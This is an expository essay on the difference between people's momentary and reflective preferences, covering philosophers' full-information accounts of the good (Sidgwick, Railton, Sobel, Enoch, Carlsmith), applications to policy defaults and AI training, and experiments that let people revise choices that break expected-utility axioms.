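# Reflective and In-the-Moment Preferences: Eliciting What People Would Want Under Idealised Conditions

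## What momentary and reflective preferences are

People often choose one thing on the spot and another after they have learned more, calmed down or lived with the result. Idealised preference elicitation covers the methods that economists, philosophers and AI researchers use to find out what people would want if they chose under better conditions than usual. Some methods involve only imagining these conditions, while others partly create them, for instance by giving people more time or a second look at an earlier answer.

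In *From Cashews to Nudges*, the economist Richard Thaler (2018) recalls, for example, putting out a bowl of cashews for fellow graduate students while dinner was cooking. They quickly ate half of it, so he took the rest to the pantry, and when he came back everyone thanked him. The guests soon began to wonder why they were pleased, since economic theory holds that people always prefer more options to fewer because they can turn the extra one down.

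A *momentary preference* is what a person chooses or approves of in the moment, given their current state and information. While the bowl was in reach, each guest's momentary preference was for another nut. A *reflective preference* is what the same person chooses or approves of after more information, thought, calm or experience of the results. The guests' approval once the bowl was gone was a reflective preference. Thanks at a dinner party are weak evidence of approval, but Thaler, who was one of the eaters, says they were worried that they would eat too many with the nuts nearby.

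Someone who only watched Thaler's guests eat would have concluded that they wanted the nuts. Economists call a preference inferred from what someone actually chose a *revealed preference*. *Elicitation* means any procedure for finding out what someone prefers. Watching choices is one such procedure, and others can give different answers. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, point out that an economist can ask a diner four hours before a meal how many courses she plans to eat, whereas her behaviour shows only what she orders at the table. *Idealisation* replaces a person's actual conditions of choice with better ones, in thought or in practice. Asking Thaler's guests how many nuts they meant to eat before they saw the bowl would have been a crude practical version.

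Behaviour alone settles little about what a person wants. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a variant in which a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and the host must decide whether to refill the bowl. If the guest loves chips, the host might be right to refill it. But the guest may be hoping, even while reaching for the next chip, that the host will move the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably welcome a refill.

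### A notation for choices

Write *c(i, S, k)* for what person *i* picks from the options *S* under conditions *k*. The conditions include the person's information, the time they have, their mood, the wording of the question and what happens if they do nothing. Then:

- a momentary preference is *c(i, S, k₀)*, where *k₀* stands for the conditions on the spot;
- a reflective preference is *c(i, S, k₁)*, where *k₁* stands for better conditions that the person has actually reached;
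- an *idealised preference* is *c(i, S, k\*)*, where *k\** stands for ideal conditions that somebody has specified, whether or not the person ever reaches them.

Textbook choice theory usually represents only the options. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of preferences, for example, *C(B)* is whatever the person chooses from the set *B*. Leaving out *k* is harmless if *k* doesn't affect the choice, but its effect can be very large. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. The change kept the same options and altered only what happened if employees did nothing. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after they were hired. When they were enrolled automatically and could opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan.

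The notation also shows that a claim about what someone "really" wants has no definite content until *k\** is specified. The philosopher Richard Arneson, whom the Encyclopedia quotes, requires thorough deliberation "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly", and without errors of reasoning. Others appeal to an ideal adviser, an imagined, fully informed and rational version of the person whose wishes for the actual person define that person's good. The economist John Harsanyi requires less in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, where he defines a person's informed preferences as those the person would have after making full use of all the relevant information. His definition does not mention mood, so a fully informed but angry person might satisfy it and still fail Arneson's.

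### Four reasons why the choices differ

Momentary preferences can rest on missing or false information. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has a bad case of pneumonia and prefers medicine B because he believes it is the best treatment. Medicine A is better, and he would have preferred it had he known the medical facts. Beshears and colleagues give a financial example. In surveys, workers on average rate their own employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so a worker who puts all her retirement savings into that stock is probably showing, among other things, confusion about risk.

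A person can have the facts and still reason wrongly from them. Funds that track the S&P 500 share index are nearly identical, yet the most expensive charge about ten times as much as the cheapest, and Beshears and colleagues found that differences in customer service do not explain the gap. An investor who sees the fees and picks an expensive fund has probably failed to work out how much the fees will cost.

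Inconsistent choices do not prove that someone has made a mistake, however. In *Debiasing or regularisation?*, Sugden (2022) imagines a prizewinner who can take €100 for certain or an even chance of €250 or nothing. The gamble looks attractive if she thinks of both prizes as gains, but if she thinks of the €100 as already hers, she may keep it rather than risk it. Sugden argues that neither way of looking at the prize is the correct one.

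A passing state such as hunger, anger or craving can change a choice without changing any belief. The guest who reaches for a cashew, for example, has no false beliefs about cashews. The Encyclopedia notes that eating varies with blood sugar and that many behaviours change with age, though people can often resist such influences. It suggests treating these bodily changes as closely tied to changes in preference.

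**A person's values can change.** Children outgrow their favourite activities and take up others. An adult may take up an art form to appreciate it better, and succeed. In the notation, the other three causes all belong to *k*, while a change in values replaces the chooser *i* with a somewhat different one.

False beliefs and slips in reasoning look like mistakes because we can judge them by a standard outside the choice itself. Only one of the two medicines works against Ron's pneumonia. Ron would also accept the correction, since he asked for B only because he wants to get well. Giving weight to his informed preference serves an aim he already has.

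Nothing comparable is available for hunger. Saying that the calm person should overrule the hungry one is a judgement about whose view should count, and medical or arithmetical facts do not supply it. Economic modellers generally settle the question by assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues divide a person into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and explicitly treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the actual ones. In Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's model, a farsighted Planner tries to restrain a Doer who cares only about present pleasure. Yet the Planner's goal is to maximise the sum of the Doer's pleasures over time, so the enjoyment of a cashew still counts.

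Harsanyi tests his view against the case of drug addiction. If an addict carefully considers the relevant facts, decides he would be better off without the drug, and shows he is serious by seeking medical help, then Harsanyi counts this as his informed preference, even if he gives in to nearly every urge. Harsanyi also accepts the opposite conclusion if the addict reaches it with the same care. People dying in pain may well choose to keep taking painkillers, though Freud, in his last illness, refused strong ones because he wanted to think clearly. Harsanyi's rule relies on the person's own judgement, but always the judgement he makes on reflection. It does not refute the view that a craving, or a flash of anger at an insult, can show what matters to a person.

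Changes in values raise the same difficulty over longer periods. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that when someone's values drift, or when they deliberately take up a new way of life, the later preferences are in no sense more informed or more rational than the earlier ones. Later preferences may even deserve less trust if they have adapted to oppression or addiction. One could count the preferences from every period of a life, but someone would then have to decide how much weight each period gets. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person still supports a course of events from the standpoint of their preferences at a final time *T*. The paper acknowledges that the result depends on *T*. For example, someone who leaves school at sixteen may support that decision at twenty but regret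 it at forty.

In practice an observer often cannot tell which cause is at work. At one company that Beshears and colleagues discuss, two thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of these undersavers planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Procrastination could explain this, and perhaps so could a wish to sound responsible in a survey, but ignorance of the shortfall could not, since the employees reported it themselves. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes the same problem with moral choices. Laypeople decided hypothetical cases of who should receive a kidney, and their preferences shifted within days. The choices alone could not show why, and the paper recommends also asking people for their reasons.

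### Imagining ideal conditions and approximating them

Harsanyi acknowledges that informed preferences are theoretical constructs, which nobody can observe directly. This hardly matters for Ron, because he lacks only one fact and his aim is clear, so anyone can work out what he would choose. It matters a lot for someone deciding whether to change career, since "all relevant information" would include what the new work feels like after ten years. The Encyclopedia concludes that there seems to be no easy way to determine a person's ideally considered preferences from their actual preferences and circumstances.

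Practical idealisation replaces *k\** with a *k₁* that people can reach. Researchers let people revise conflicting choices, ask them to choose in advance, have them rate a result after a delay, guide them through a discussion, or correct their answers statistically. Unlike imagined conditions, which provide only a definition, these methods produce data. But the data concern *k₁*, and how far *k₁* falls short of *k\** is usually a matter of opinion.

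Statistical correction differs from the other methods because the person never experiences better conditions. Sugden discusses a version that Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed in 2001 for health surveys. They fit a model to people's answers to estimate how much an extra dislike of losses and a tendency to misweigh probabilities have shifted those answers. Then they recalculate each person's valuations without these effects. They would have preferred to have an interviewer go over the inconsistent choices with each person, and they offered the correction as a "quick and dirty" substitute.

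*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* proposes screening opinion data before using them for public policy. Researchers would check that answers stay the same when the wording or order of the questions changes, discard answers that depend on a passing mood, and make sure people understand the issue and have ample time to think. According to the paper, this cannot remove such biases entirely.

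Giving people information also does not guarantee that they will *make full use* of it, as Harsanyi's definition requires. Beshears and colleagues describe a two-page survey that taught employees about taking advantage of their employer's matching contributions to a savings plan. Those who had not joined still did not join, even though they were old enough to withdraw the money without penalty and so were turning down free money. Experience seems to teach more. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as people with at least four years' experience, and each time someone pays a fee, their chance of paying it again the next month falls by a third.

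A procedure meant to improve *k* may also change *i*. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which uses a language model to guide people through a reflective dialogue, assumes that people in new situations rarely have preferences ready beforehand and instead form them by reflecting. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends recording a user's first judgement of an AI system's output in context and returning to it once the consequences are known. It reports that users sometimes reconstruct their preferences during this process. If so, the later judgement is partly a product of the procedure, and researchers cannot simply treat it as a more accurate measurement of a preference the user already had.

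### Why the difference matters for policy and for AI

An official judging whether automatic enrolment in a savings plan is a good policy cannot just look at what workers choose, because the policy itself sets part of *k*. Nearly everyone stays in under automatic enrolment, and most people stay out under the older rule, so workers will seem to approve of whichever rule is in force. She needs evidence from other conditions, such as requiring every worker to answer yes or no by a deadline. Beshears and colleagues report that this produces an enrolment rate between the two, slightly closer to the automatic one. They advise that a government may offer guidance that people are free to ignore, such as a default with an opt-out, when several ways of measuring people's interests agree, but should withdraw when the measures conflict.

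Someone who trains an AI system on human behaviour is in a similar position, since the system helps to create the conditions in which people then choose. Kleinberg and colleagues work this out for an online platform that sincerely wants to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay. In their model, a user's forward-looking self gets an average value *v* from each item it still wants, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it wants more. Every item also costs *W*, the value of the time elsewhere. The impulsive self, with probability *p* at each step, moves on to the next item regardless. A session then contains on average 1/(1 − *q*) items that the user wants and *p*/(1 − *p*) that the user does not, and its expected benefit is

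(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* · *p*/(1 − *p*).

For example, if *W* = 1, *v* = 1.2 and *q* = 0.9, a user with no impulsive self sees ten items and comes out 2 units ahead. If the platform switches to more tempting content and *p* rises to 0.5, the session grows to eleven items and the benefit falls to 1. More worthwhile content could also lengthen the session to eleven items, by raising *q* slightly, but the benefit would then rise to 2.2. The platform's records would look the same in both cases. At *p* = 0.75, the session would last thirteen items and leave the user 1 unit worse off, so a user who foresees this stops visiting.

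Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate or rank highly, so it does not have to infer preferences from the length of a visit. But a rating given within seconds still expresses a momentary preference, and Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that preferences can reflect superficial or fleeting desires. *Constructive Alignment* adds that people may come to regret what pleased them at the time and may come to affirm what felt burdensome. A system trained only on immediate reactions would learn to supply too much of what people later regret and too little of what they later affirm.

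## Philosophers' accounts of ideal conditions

Philosophers have mostly specified ideal conditions (*k\** in the notation above) to define what is good for a person. On the theories in this section, something is good for you because you would want it under ideal conditions. In most of these theories, the chooser knows all the relevant facts, which is why philosophers call them full-information theories.

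*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives two cases that show why what people actually want is a poor definition of their good. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want to try it, although he would love it. Sobel traces the usual solution to John Stuart Mill, who proposed comparing two things by asking people who know both.

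### What the accounts change about the chooser

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered defining the desirable as what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what attaining it would be like. Someone thinking of becoming a doctor has the intellectual forecast if she knows how many nights she will work. To have the emotional forecast, she must also feel in advance what the fortieth of those nights is like. The forecast covers every course of action open to her, so she also foresees the lives she would give up.

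John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applied the idea to whole plans of life. He held that a person's good depends on the plan she would adopt after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, including "what it would be like to carry out these plans". In this reflection, she would make no errors of reasoning and be under no illusion about what she wants. Rawls called this deliberative rationality. He did not expect anyone to achieve it in full, and he thought people should go on deliberating only as long as a better plan is likely to be worth the time and effort. A person can therefore plan sensibly, based on what she knows, and still miss the plan she would have chosen with full information.

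Harsanyi's definition of informed preferences, described earlier, leaves out the chooser's mood, but his older essay, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), included it. The essay defines a person's "true preferences" as those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the "state of mind most conducive to rational choice". This excludes the preferences of someone who is fully informed but furious. Harsanyi also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice when adding up a society's preferences. A sadist might still want to hurt people when fully informed and calm, so Harsanyi needed a separate, moral reason to exclude that preference.

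Richard Brandt tried to do without moral judgements. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he described what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a process in which a person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind "in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time". A desire that survives this process is rational. Suppose a man avoids all dogs because one bit him when he was four. If he vividly recalls, whenever he meets a dog, that very few bite, his aversion will probably fade, and Brandt would then call it irrational. Only the facts may change the desire, so Brandt rules out praise, threats, value-laden language and the influence of an admired person. He also limits the facts to those available in the person's own day, which makes his ideal conditions less remote than Sidgwick's.

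### Lonnie and the ideal adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines an improved version, *A*+, of an actual person, *A*. *A*+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows everything about *A*'s body, mind, history and surroundings, and never errs in choosing means to his ends. Railton then asks what *A*+ would want *A* to want, or to seek, if *A*+ were in *A*'s actual circumstances.

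Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. Lonnie is homesick, has an upset stomach and craves a tall glass of milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated. Milk, which is hard to digest, would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie finds clear liquids and what will happen if Lonnie goes without them. He would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, which would soon make him feel better and even ease the homesickness. Railton concludes that clear liquids are good for Lonnie, although Lonnie wants milk.

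What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself can differ from what he would want for Lonnie. The two could well match for the drink, since Lonnie-Plus would be just as thirsty. But if Lonnie were standing outside a pharmacy, he would do well to go in and ask what is wrong with him, whereas Lonnie-Plus already knows and has no use for a pharmacist. Railton makes the point about knowledge in general. *A*+ wants no more information for himself, because there is none left to get, but he might want more if he were put back in *A*'s place. Intelligence can also make their wants differ, since Lonnie-Plus might like to spend the afternoon on a mathematical problem that would only bore Lonnie.

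Railton's version therefore uses two sets of conditions. Sidgwick's chooser judges under *k\** and chooses for herself. Lonnie-Plus, the ideal adviser described in the previous section, also judges under *k\**, but he evaluates options for Lonnie under *k₀*, where Lonnie is still ignorant and has an upset stomach.

Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make clear liquids good for him. The wishes of his adviser, Lonnie-Plus, respond to those facts and do not make the liquids good. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and puts the chance of a certain rate of decay at one fifth. The laws of physics explain her estimate, not the other way round.

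Lonnie can also get closer to his own good without an adviser. As Railton continues the story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. He then sees a sign for 7-Up, buys some because it is familiar, and wakes up much better the next morning. After a few more such trips, he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. Railton thinks that many wants improve in this way, but he warns that the process is unreliable and that people can live a normal life without ever noticing some of their most basic interests. The process works best when results come quickly and have an obvious cause, so it suits treating an upset stomach much better than choosing a career.

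Unlike Harsanyi, Railton excludes nothing from a person's good on moral grounds. He says that some people may be made in such a way that rather unappealing things are essential to their flourishing. He would rather call those things morally bad than deny that they are good for the person.

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), also relies on the advice of an improved self, but he uses it to explain reasons for action in general, not just a person's own good. His fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes making one's desires more coherent and unified, which can mean dropping some and acquiring others. Smith expects all fully rational people to come to agree about what to do in any given circumstances. Railton's account doesn't need such agreement, and he expects people's interests to be alike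 only as far as their constitutions and situations are.

### Whether one mind can compare every life

Lonnie-Plus only has to compare two drinks, but to say which life would be best for Lonnie, he would have to know what every possible life is like from the inside. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. He illustrates the difficulty in a later article with first kisses. A person might have had any of many first kisses, but an adviser who has already experienced several of them cannot experience the next as someone who had never kissed anyone would. Experiencing one possible life therefore prevents her from learning what another is like.

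Connie Rosati raised a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). People take in facts through a particular temperament and set of concerns. A contemplative nun and a commodities trader each need a certain character to appreciate their own life, and no single character seems able to appreciate both. Even an adviser who lived one life, forgot it, lived the other and then recovered all her memories would have a particular temperament when she recovered them. Depending on that temperament, she might remember the silence of the convent with longing or with boredom.

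Railton anticipated part of this. He points out that we can often say with some confidence how a small change in belief would alter a desire. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A very large change in belief can be broken into many small ones, so perhaps we can extrapolate step by step to the fully informed adviser. This works only if the order of the steps makes no difference, which Railton calls a big "if". It therefore does not help with the kisses, where the problem is that the order matters.

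A better reply is to give up the demand for a complete ranking. The adviser can compare milk with water, or one operation with another, without having lived every life. If equally well-informed advisers disagree about the convent and the trading floor, a defender can say that neither life is better for the person. The theory then doesn't rank the options in some of the largest choices people make, though it still ranks Lonnie's. Sobel had softened his position by 2009. He still thought the objections were serious, but he called informed-desire accounts the most plausible available.

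Don Loeb criticised full-information theories as a group in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995). According to Sobel, Loeb, like the other critics, worried that nobody could perfectly forecast all the options and assumed that the theories suffer if nobody can. A defender can reply by requiring less than full information. Bernard Williams required only that the chooser have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that she imagine the options accurately. Neither requires her to know the populations of distant cities, since most truths have no bearing on what an option would be like. But somebody must then decide which facts are relevant, which is hard when the chooser is unsure what she wants from life.

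Rosati also questioned the authority of a fully informed self's advice. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, her premise is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. For example, a man who hopes to become more patient may have colleagues who are worse than he knows. Full information might make him contemptuous, and he could reasonably ask why he should take advice from that version of himself. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among his motives, so the man's fully informed self would keep the wish to be patient along with the irritability. That restores the connection, but the fully informed self must still weigh the wish against the irritability, and he cannot work out how to do that by learning more about his colleagues.

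An adviser may also want things that the actual person has no sensible way of coming to want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that my fully informed self cannot want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want, so there must be a rational way for me to acquire the desire. The adviser can then reasonably recommend only what he could reliably convey to me. Lonnie's case meets this condition, since "you are dehydrated" is a short message that he could understand. An adviser who had learned the value of a life from forty years of living it might have no such message to give. Railton can partly avoid this problem, because he allows that Lonnie-Plus may want Lonnie only to *act* in a way that would satisfy the better desire, which Lonnie could do without sharing Lonnie-Plus's reasons.

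### Whether facts have a neutral form

Brandt's method depends on presenting facts vividly. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that the same fact can be presented in different ways, and that the presentation affects what a person then wants. A surgeon, for example, can tell a patient that ninety out of a hundred people survive an operation, or that ten out of a hundred die. She can show him a table of outcomes or introduce him to a widow. All of this might be accurate, yet he could want the operation after one presentation and dread it after another. The requirement that facts be "ideally vivid" does not settle which presentation the surgeon should use. Repetition does not settle it either, since a distressing picture may have more effect the second time and much less the fiftieth.

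When the facts concern what an experience would be like for the chooser, the best way to present them is the one that leads him to expect what he will actually feel. A film that makes recovery from surgery look worse than patients find it is misleading, however vivid it is. Sobel's 2009 defence of idealisation relies on this kind of accuracy.

The answer does not extend to facts about other people. In *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on this family of theories, Carlsmith (2021) describes Denny, who knows that $10,000 given to a malaria charity would save several lives in expectation but is inclined to spend it on a grand piano. Denny would give the money away if he imagined those lives more vividly, but he could also imagine the piano more vividly. It is unclear how vividly he should imagine the lives, because he will never have those people's experiences and so cannot check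 what he imagines against what he later feels.

A defender could present the facts in every reasonable form and trust only the desires that stay the same. If the patient still wants the operation after hearing both statistics, seeing the table and meeting the widow, the choice of presentation no longer matters much. If he keeps changing his mind, Velleman's objection stands, and the defender should not claim to know what the patient would want when fully informed.

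### Enoch's challenge

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that our attitudes determine what is good should want to improve those attitudes. His objection applies even if the ideal conditions are possible. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time, which the watch may fail to show. If the time were by definition whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make it wrong. Enoch thinks that full-information theorists are in this second position. They can say that better-informed desires are a better guide to what is good, but that suggests that something is good independently of our desires, which the theory was meant to avoid.

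Enoch also considers other justifications. Informed desires fit our judgements about particular cases better than actual desires do, but he replies that one can always adjust a theory until it gives the results one wants. Lewis had observed that people who are unsure whether something is good for them try to imagine it more fully. Enoch answers that they do so because they implicitly believe in independent facts about value, whether or not there are any. He concedes that his argument has less force against a philosopher who openly proposes to revise the ordinary concept of value. This is a large concession because, as Sobel notes, Brandt, Lewis, Williams and Railton all presented their views in roughly that spirit.

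Sobel's main reply begins with a careful test to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The tester has her cleanse her palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry each time, and varies the order so that the toothpaste she used that morning does not bias the result against whichever flavour comes first. The tester can justify each of these idealisations without any view about which flavour ought to win, and could even run the test double-blind. The precautions help the taster to know what each flavour is really like, and her liking then determines which one wins.

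Sobel says that full information has the same purpose. If I want something only because I have a false picture of it, in a sense I do not want the thing as it actually is. Enoch also argues that these theories are appealing because they tie a person's good to the person as she is, so her actual desires ought to have priority. Sobel answers that a good need not feel alien to someone just because she does not yet want it. Parents tell children to try a food because they might like it, and nobody thinks it strange to ask local people which restaurants are good. Enoch restated his challenge in a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

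Sobel's reply seems right, but it justifies only one kind of condition, that the person knows what the options are like. A furious person may know exactly what revenge would be like and want it all the more. Sobel's reasoning would justify Harsanyi's requirement of a calm state of mind only where anger distorts how people see the options, which it probably does only in some cases. Smith's requirement that desires be coherent needs a separate justification. The ice-cream test also assumes that the taster's tastes stay the same from one spoonful to the next, whereas ten years in a new profession may change what someone likes.

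### When idealisations disagree

Carlsmith asks what happens if several idealisations are equally good but give different answers. He imagines a machine whose goal of making paperclips is written in a particular place in its program. Its engineers could make it more intelligent and then check that the goal had not changed. Nobody can do this for a human, whose desires, habits and principles are mixed together and partly in conflict. Idealisation theories define a person's real values as whatever the right procedure produces, so those values cannot be used to check whether the procedure was the right one.

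Suppose you think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that a certain novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, would turn you into an egoist. It is unclear whether your fully informed self should have read it. A self who has read it will say it was eye-opening, but one who hasn't may call it brainwashing. Carlsmith makes the same point about a machine that produces bliss and whose users come to regard time in it as the highest good. The order of experiences may also matter, since people's values in ordinary life often depend on whom they happened to meet first.

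Requiring a person's preferences to be consistent can still leave several possible rankings. In Carlsmith's example, Francene prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She will pay a little to swap her ticket for one she prefers, so she can pay three times and end up with the ticket she started with. Carlsmith supposes that on reflection she would put New York first and Los Angeles last, giving up her preference for Los Angeles over New York. Giving up either of the other two preferences instead would make her just as consistent, but would put San Francisco or Los Angeles first.

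One could let the person choose the idealising procedure. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal about what an AI should aim for, does this in part. But people's preferences about procedures can also conflict or be mistaken. Someone might favour a procedure that stops him from ever learning certain facts. Letting the *idealised* person choose is circular, because we need a procedure to determine who that is. The idealised person's approval is also too weak a test, because a procedure that brainwashed people into loving paperclips could also make them grateful for it.

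Adding more reflection does not obviously help either, because any stopping point looks arbitrary. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as what ten copies of himself would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies able to review every step of their reasoning. He then wonders why he should not choose a hundred copies, or a billion years.

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that all these procedures might still reach the same result, but he knows of no guarantee that they will, and it would be risky to act as if there were one. Someone who defers to an idealised self may lose what he already cares about. For example, an altruist with firm convictions has something to lose if he hands his decisions over to a procedure that may turn him into an egoist. This risk is overlooked if he reasons that he loses nothing by deferring, because either the procedures agree and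 he learns the truth, or they disagree and nothing was at stake.

If the procedures do disagree and no fact selects one, some claims about idealised preferences survive. Let *K* be the set of idealisations that are equally defensible. Then:

- *A* is better than *B* for person *i* if *i* would choose *A* over *B* under every *k* in *K*;
- *B* is better than *A* if *i* would choose *B* over *A* under every *k* in *K*;
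- in all other cases, the question of which one *i* "really" prefers has no answer until somebody picks an idealisation.

Suppose *K* contains one idealisation in which the altruist reads the novel and one in which he does not. He gives his money away in one and spends it on himself in the other, so there is no fact about which he really prefers. He does not spend his life eating bricks (Carlsmith's example) in either, so it would be a mistake for him to do that. Adding idealisations to *K* can remove verdicts of this kind but cannot create new ones. A theorist who admits many idealisations will therefore be able to reach few verdicts, but needs a reason to exclude any of them.

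Carlsmith also concludes that an idealised self does not have final authority over the actual person. One of his friends was distressed by the thought that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend would be free to reject such a self, even if every idealisation procedure led to it. What the friend would want under other conditions is one more fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith still consults imagined, better-informed versions of himself, but only as advisers.

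Some wants are still worse than others. Lonnie's craving for milk, like Ron's choice of medicine in the previous section, is a mistake by the standard of his own aim. That standard becomes hard to apply when a person's aims conflict, or when the procedure would change them.

### From a definition to a method

Anyone who wants to use these theories to find out what people would prefer has to turn *k\** into conditions that people can be in. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether patients would choose a certain operation on reflection might give them the survival and death rates, introduce them to people who had the operation and people who refused it, and ask for a decision only after a night's sleep. The hospital needs to report each of these conditions, not just that the patients were "fully informed", because different conditions might have produced a different answer.

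Each condition also needs its own reason. Sobel's reason supports the meetings with former patients, which help people foresee what recovery is like. Giving both statistics is a response to Velleman. The night's sleep needs a different reason, perhaps evidence that frightened people misjudge what they are about to go through. If the hospital's only reason is that rested patients more often make the choice its doctors favour, it has chosen the condition to get the answer it wants, as Enoch suspects philosophers of doing.

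The procedure may also change the patients. Railton noticed that giving someone the knowledge and abilities of *A*+ could disturb the desires being measured, and that even asking people to reflect on their preferences tends to affect what they report. He called for a "perturbation theory", an account of how much measuring desires alters them. A hospital could start by questioning some patients only before the meetings, some only afterwards and some both times, to see whether the early questions affect the later answers.

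Finally, the hospital must decide what to do if a patient wants the operation in the evening and refuses it in the morning. It could use the later answer, but this assumes that her judgement improved overnight. It could require the same answer both times and treat anything else as undecided, which is more cautious but will leave more patients without a result. The hospital should choose its rule before it sees the answers so that they don't bias the choice, just as Sobel's ice-cream tester does not look at the labels.

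## Showing people their inconsistent choices and letting them revise

A patient may want an operation in the evening and refuse it in the morning, and neither answer shows which one to trust. One option is to ask her. In *reconciliation*, researchers show people that their choices conflict with each other, or with a rule they accept, and let them revise either or neither. The experiments in this section all concern choices between gambles, though researchers have also let people revise moral judgements.

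The rules are *choice axioms*, general requirements of consistency. One is transitivity, which requires someone who picks A over B and B over C to also pick A over C. A small set of such axioms implies expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In this theory, a person weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total.

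People break the axioms in predictable ways. Suppose someone can have $10 for certain or an 80% chance of $13.50, and takes the $10. She then chooses between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50, and goes for the $13.50. The second pair is the first pair with the same 75% chance of getting nothing added to both options, since a quarter of 80% is 20%. According to the independence axiom, an addition that both options share should make no difference. If *u* is the value she puts on an amount of money, and *u*(0) = 0, her first choice implies

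*u*(10) > 0.8 · *u*(13.50),

and her second implies

0.25 · *u*(10) < 0.2 · *u*(13.50).

Multiplying the second line by four gives the reverse of the first, so no values of *u* fit both choices.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of subjective expected utility theory, found that one of his own preferences broke an axiom of the theory. He reversed it, and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". If most people would also revise their choices after seeing the conflict, their violations are mistakes by their own standards. If they would keep both choices, perhaps they never wanted to follow the axiom.

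Reconciliation has an advantage over most of the idealisations in the previous section, because people's choices are judged by a standard they supply themselves. But an axiom rarely determines which choice to change. The woman in the example could take the safer option both times or the riskier one both times, just as Carlsmith's Francene could make her holiday preferences consistent in three ways.

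### From persuasion to paid choices

Kenneth MacCrimmon ran the pioneering experiment in 1968. Business executives made choices designed to reveal violations of the axioms and read arguments for and against each axiom. They then discussed their choices with him for about half an hour before deciding whether to revise them. According to *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), most choices agreed with the axioms either at the outset or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon had unintentionally persuaded the executives to change their choices.

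In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. Their first experiment had only 29 subjects, who made hypothetical choices, and few revised them. In a second experiment, participants read arguments on both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the independence axiom more convincing, even in a problem where most then chose as the axiom requires. Written arguments also share a weakness with MacCrimmon's discussions, since participants may respond to how well someone argues for an axiom.

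In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) took 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, through three stages without presenting any arguments.

In the first, participants saw a series of rules, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries paying between $0 and $30. For each rule, they decided whether to have it applied to their choices or to choose for themselves. Under one rule, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, someone who picks black from black, grey and white should still pick black when white is no longer available. These decisions could affect their pay. If a dice roll selected this rule at the end, the participant would pick one lottery out of three. Anyone who had accepted the rule would automatically get the same lottery when the choice narrowed to two, while anyone who had refused it would choose again.

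In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between actual lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck based on earlier experiments that had produced many violations. For example, black might be a 20% chance of $10, grey a 40% chance of $6, and white a 20% chance of $7. White is obviously worse than black, and its presence can make black look attractive. Some participants therefore picked black from all three but grey when only black and grey were available.

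In the third stage, participants saw each case where their lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, along with an explanation of the conflict. They could give up the rule, change a lottery choice, do both or do nothing. Both the original and the revised decisions could determine their pay, so they had a reason to take both seriously.

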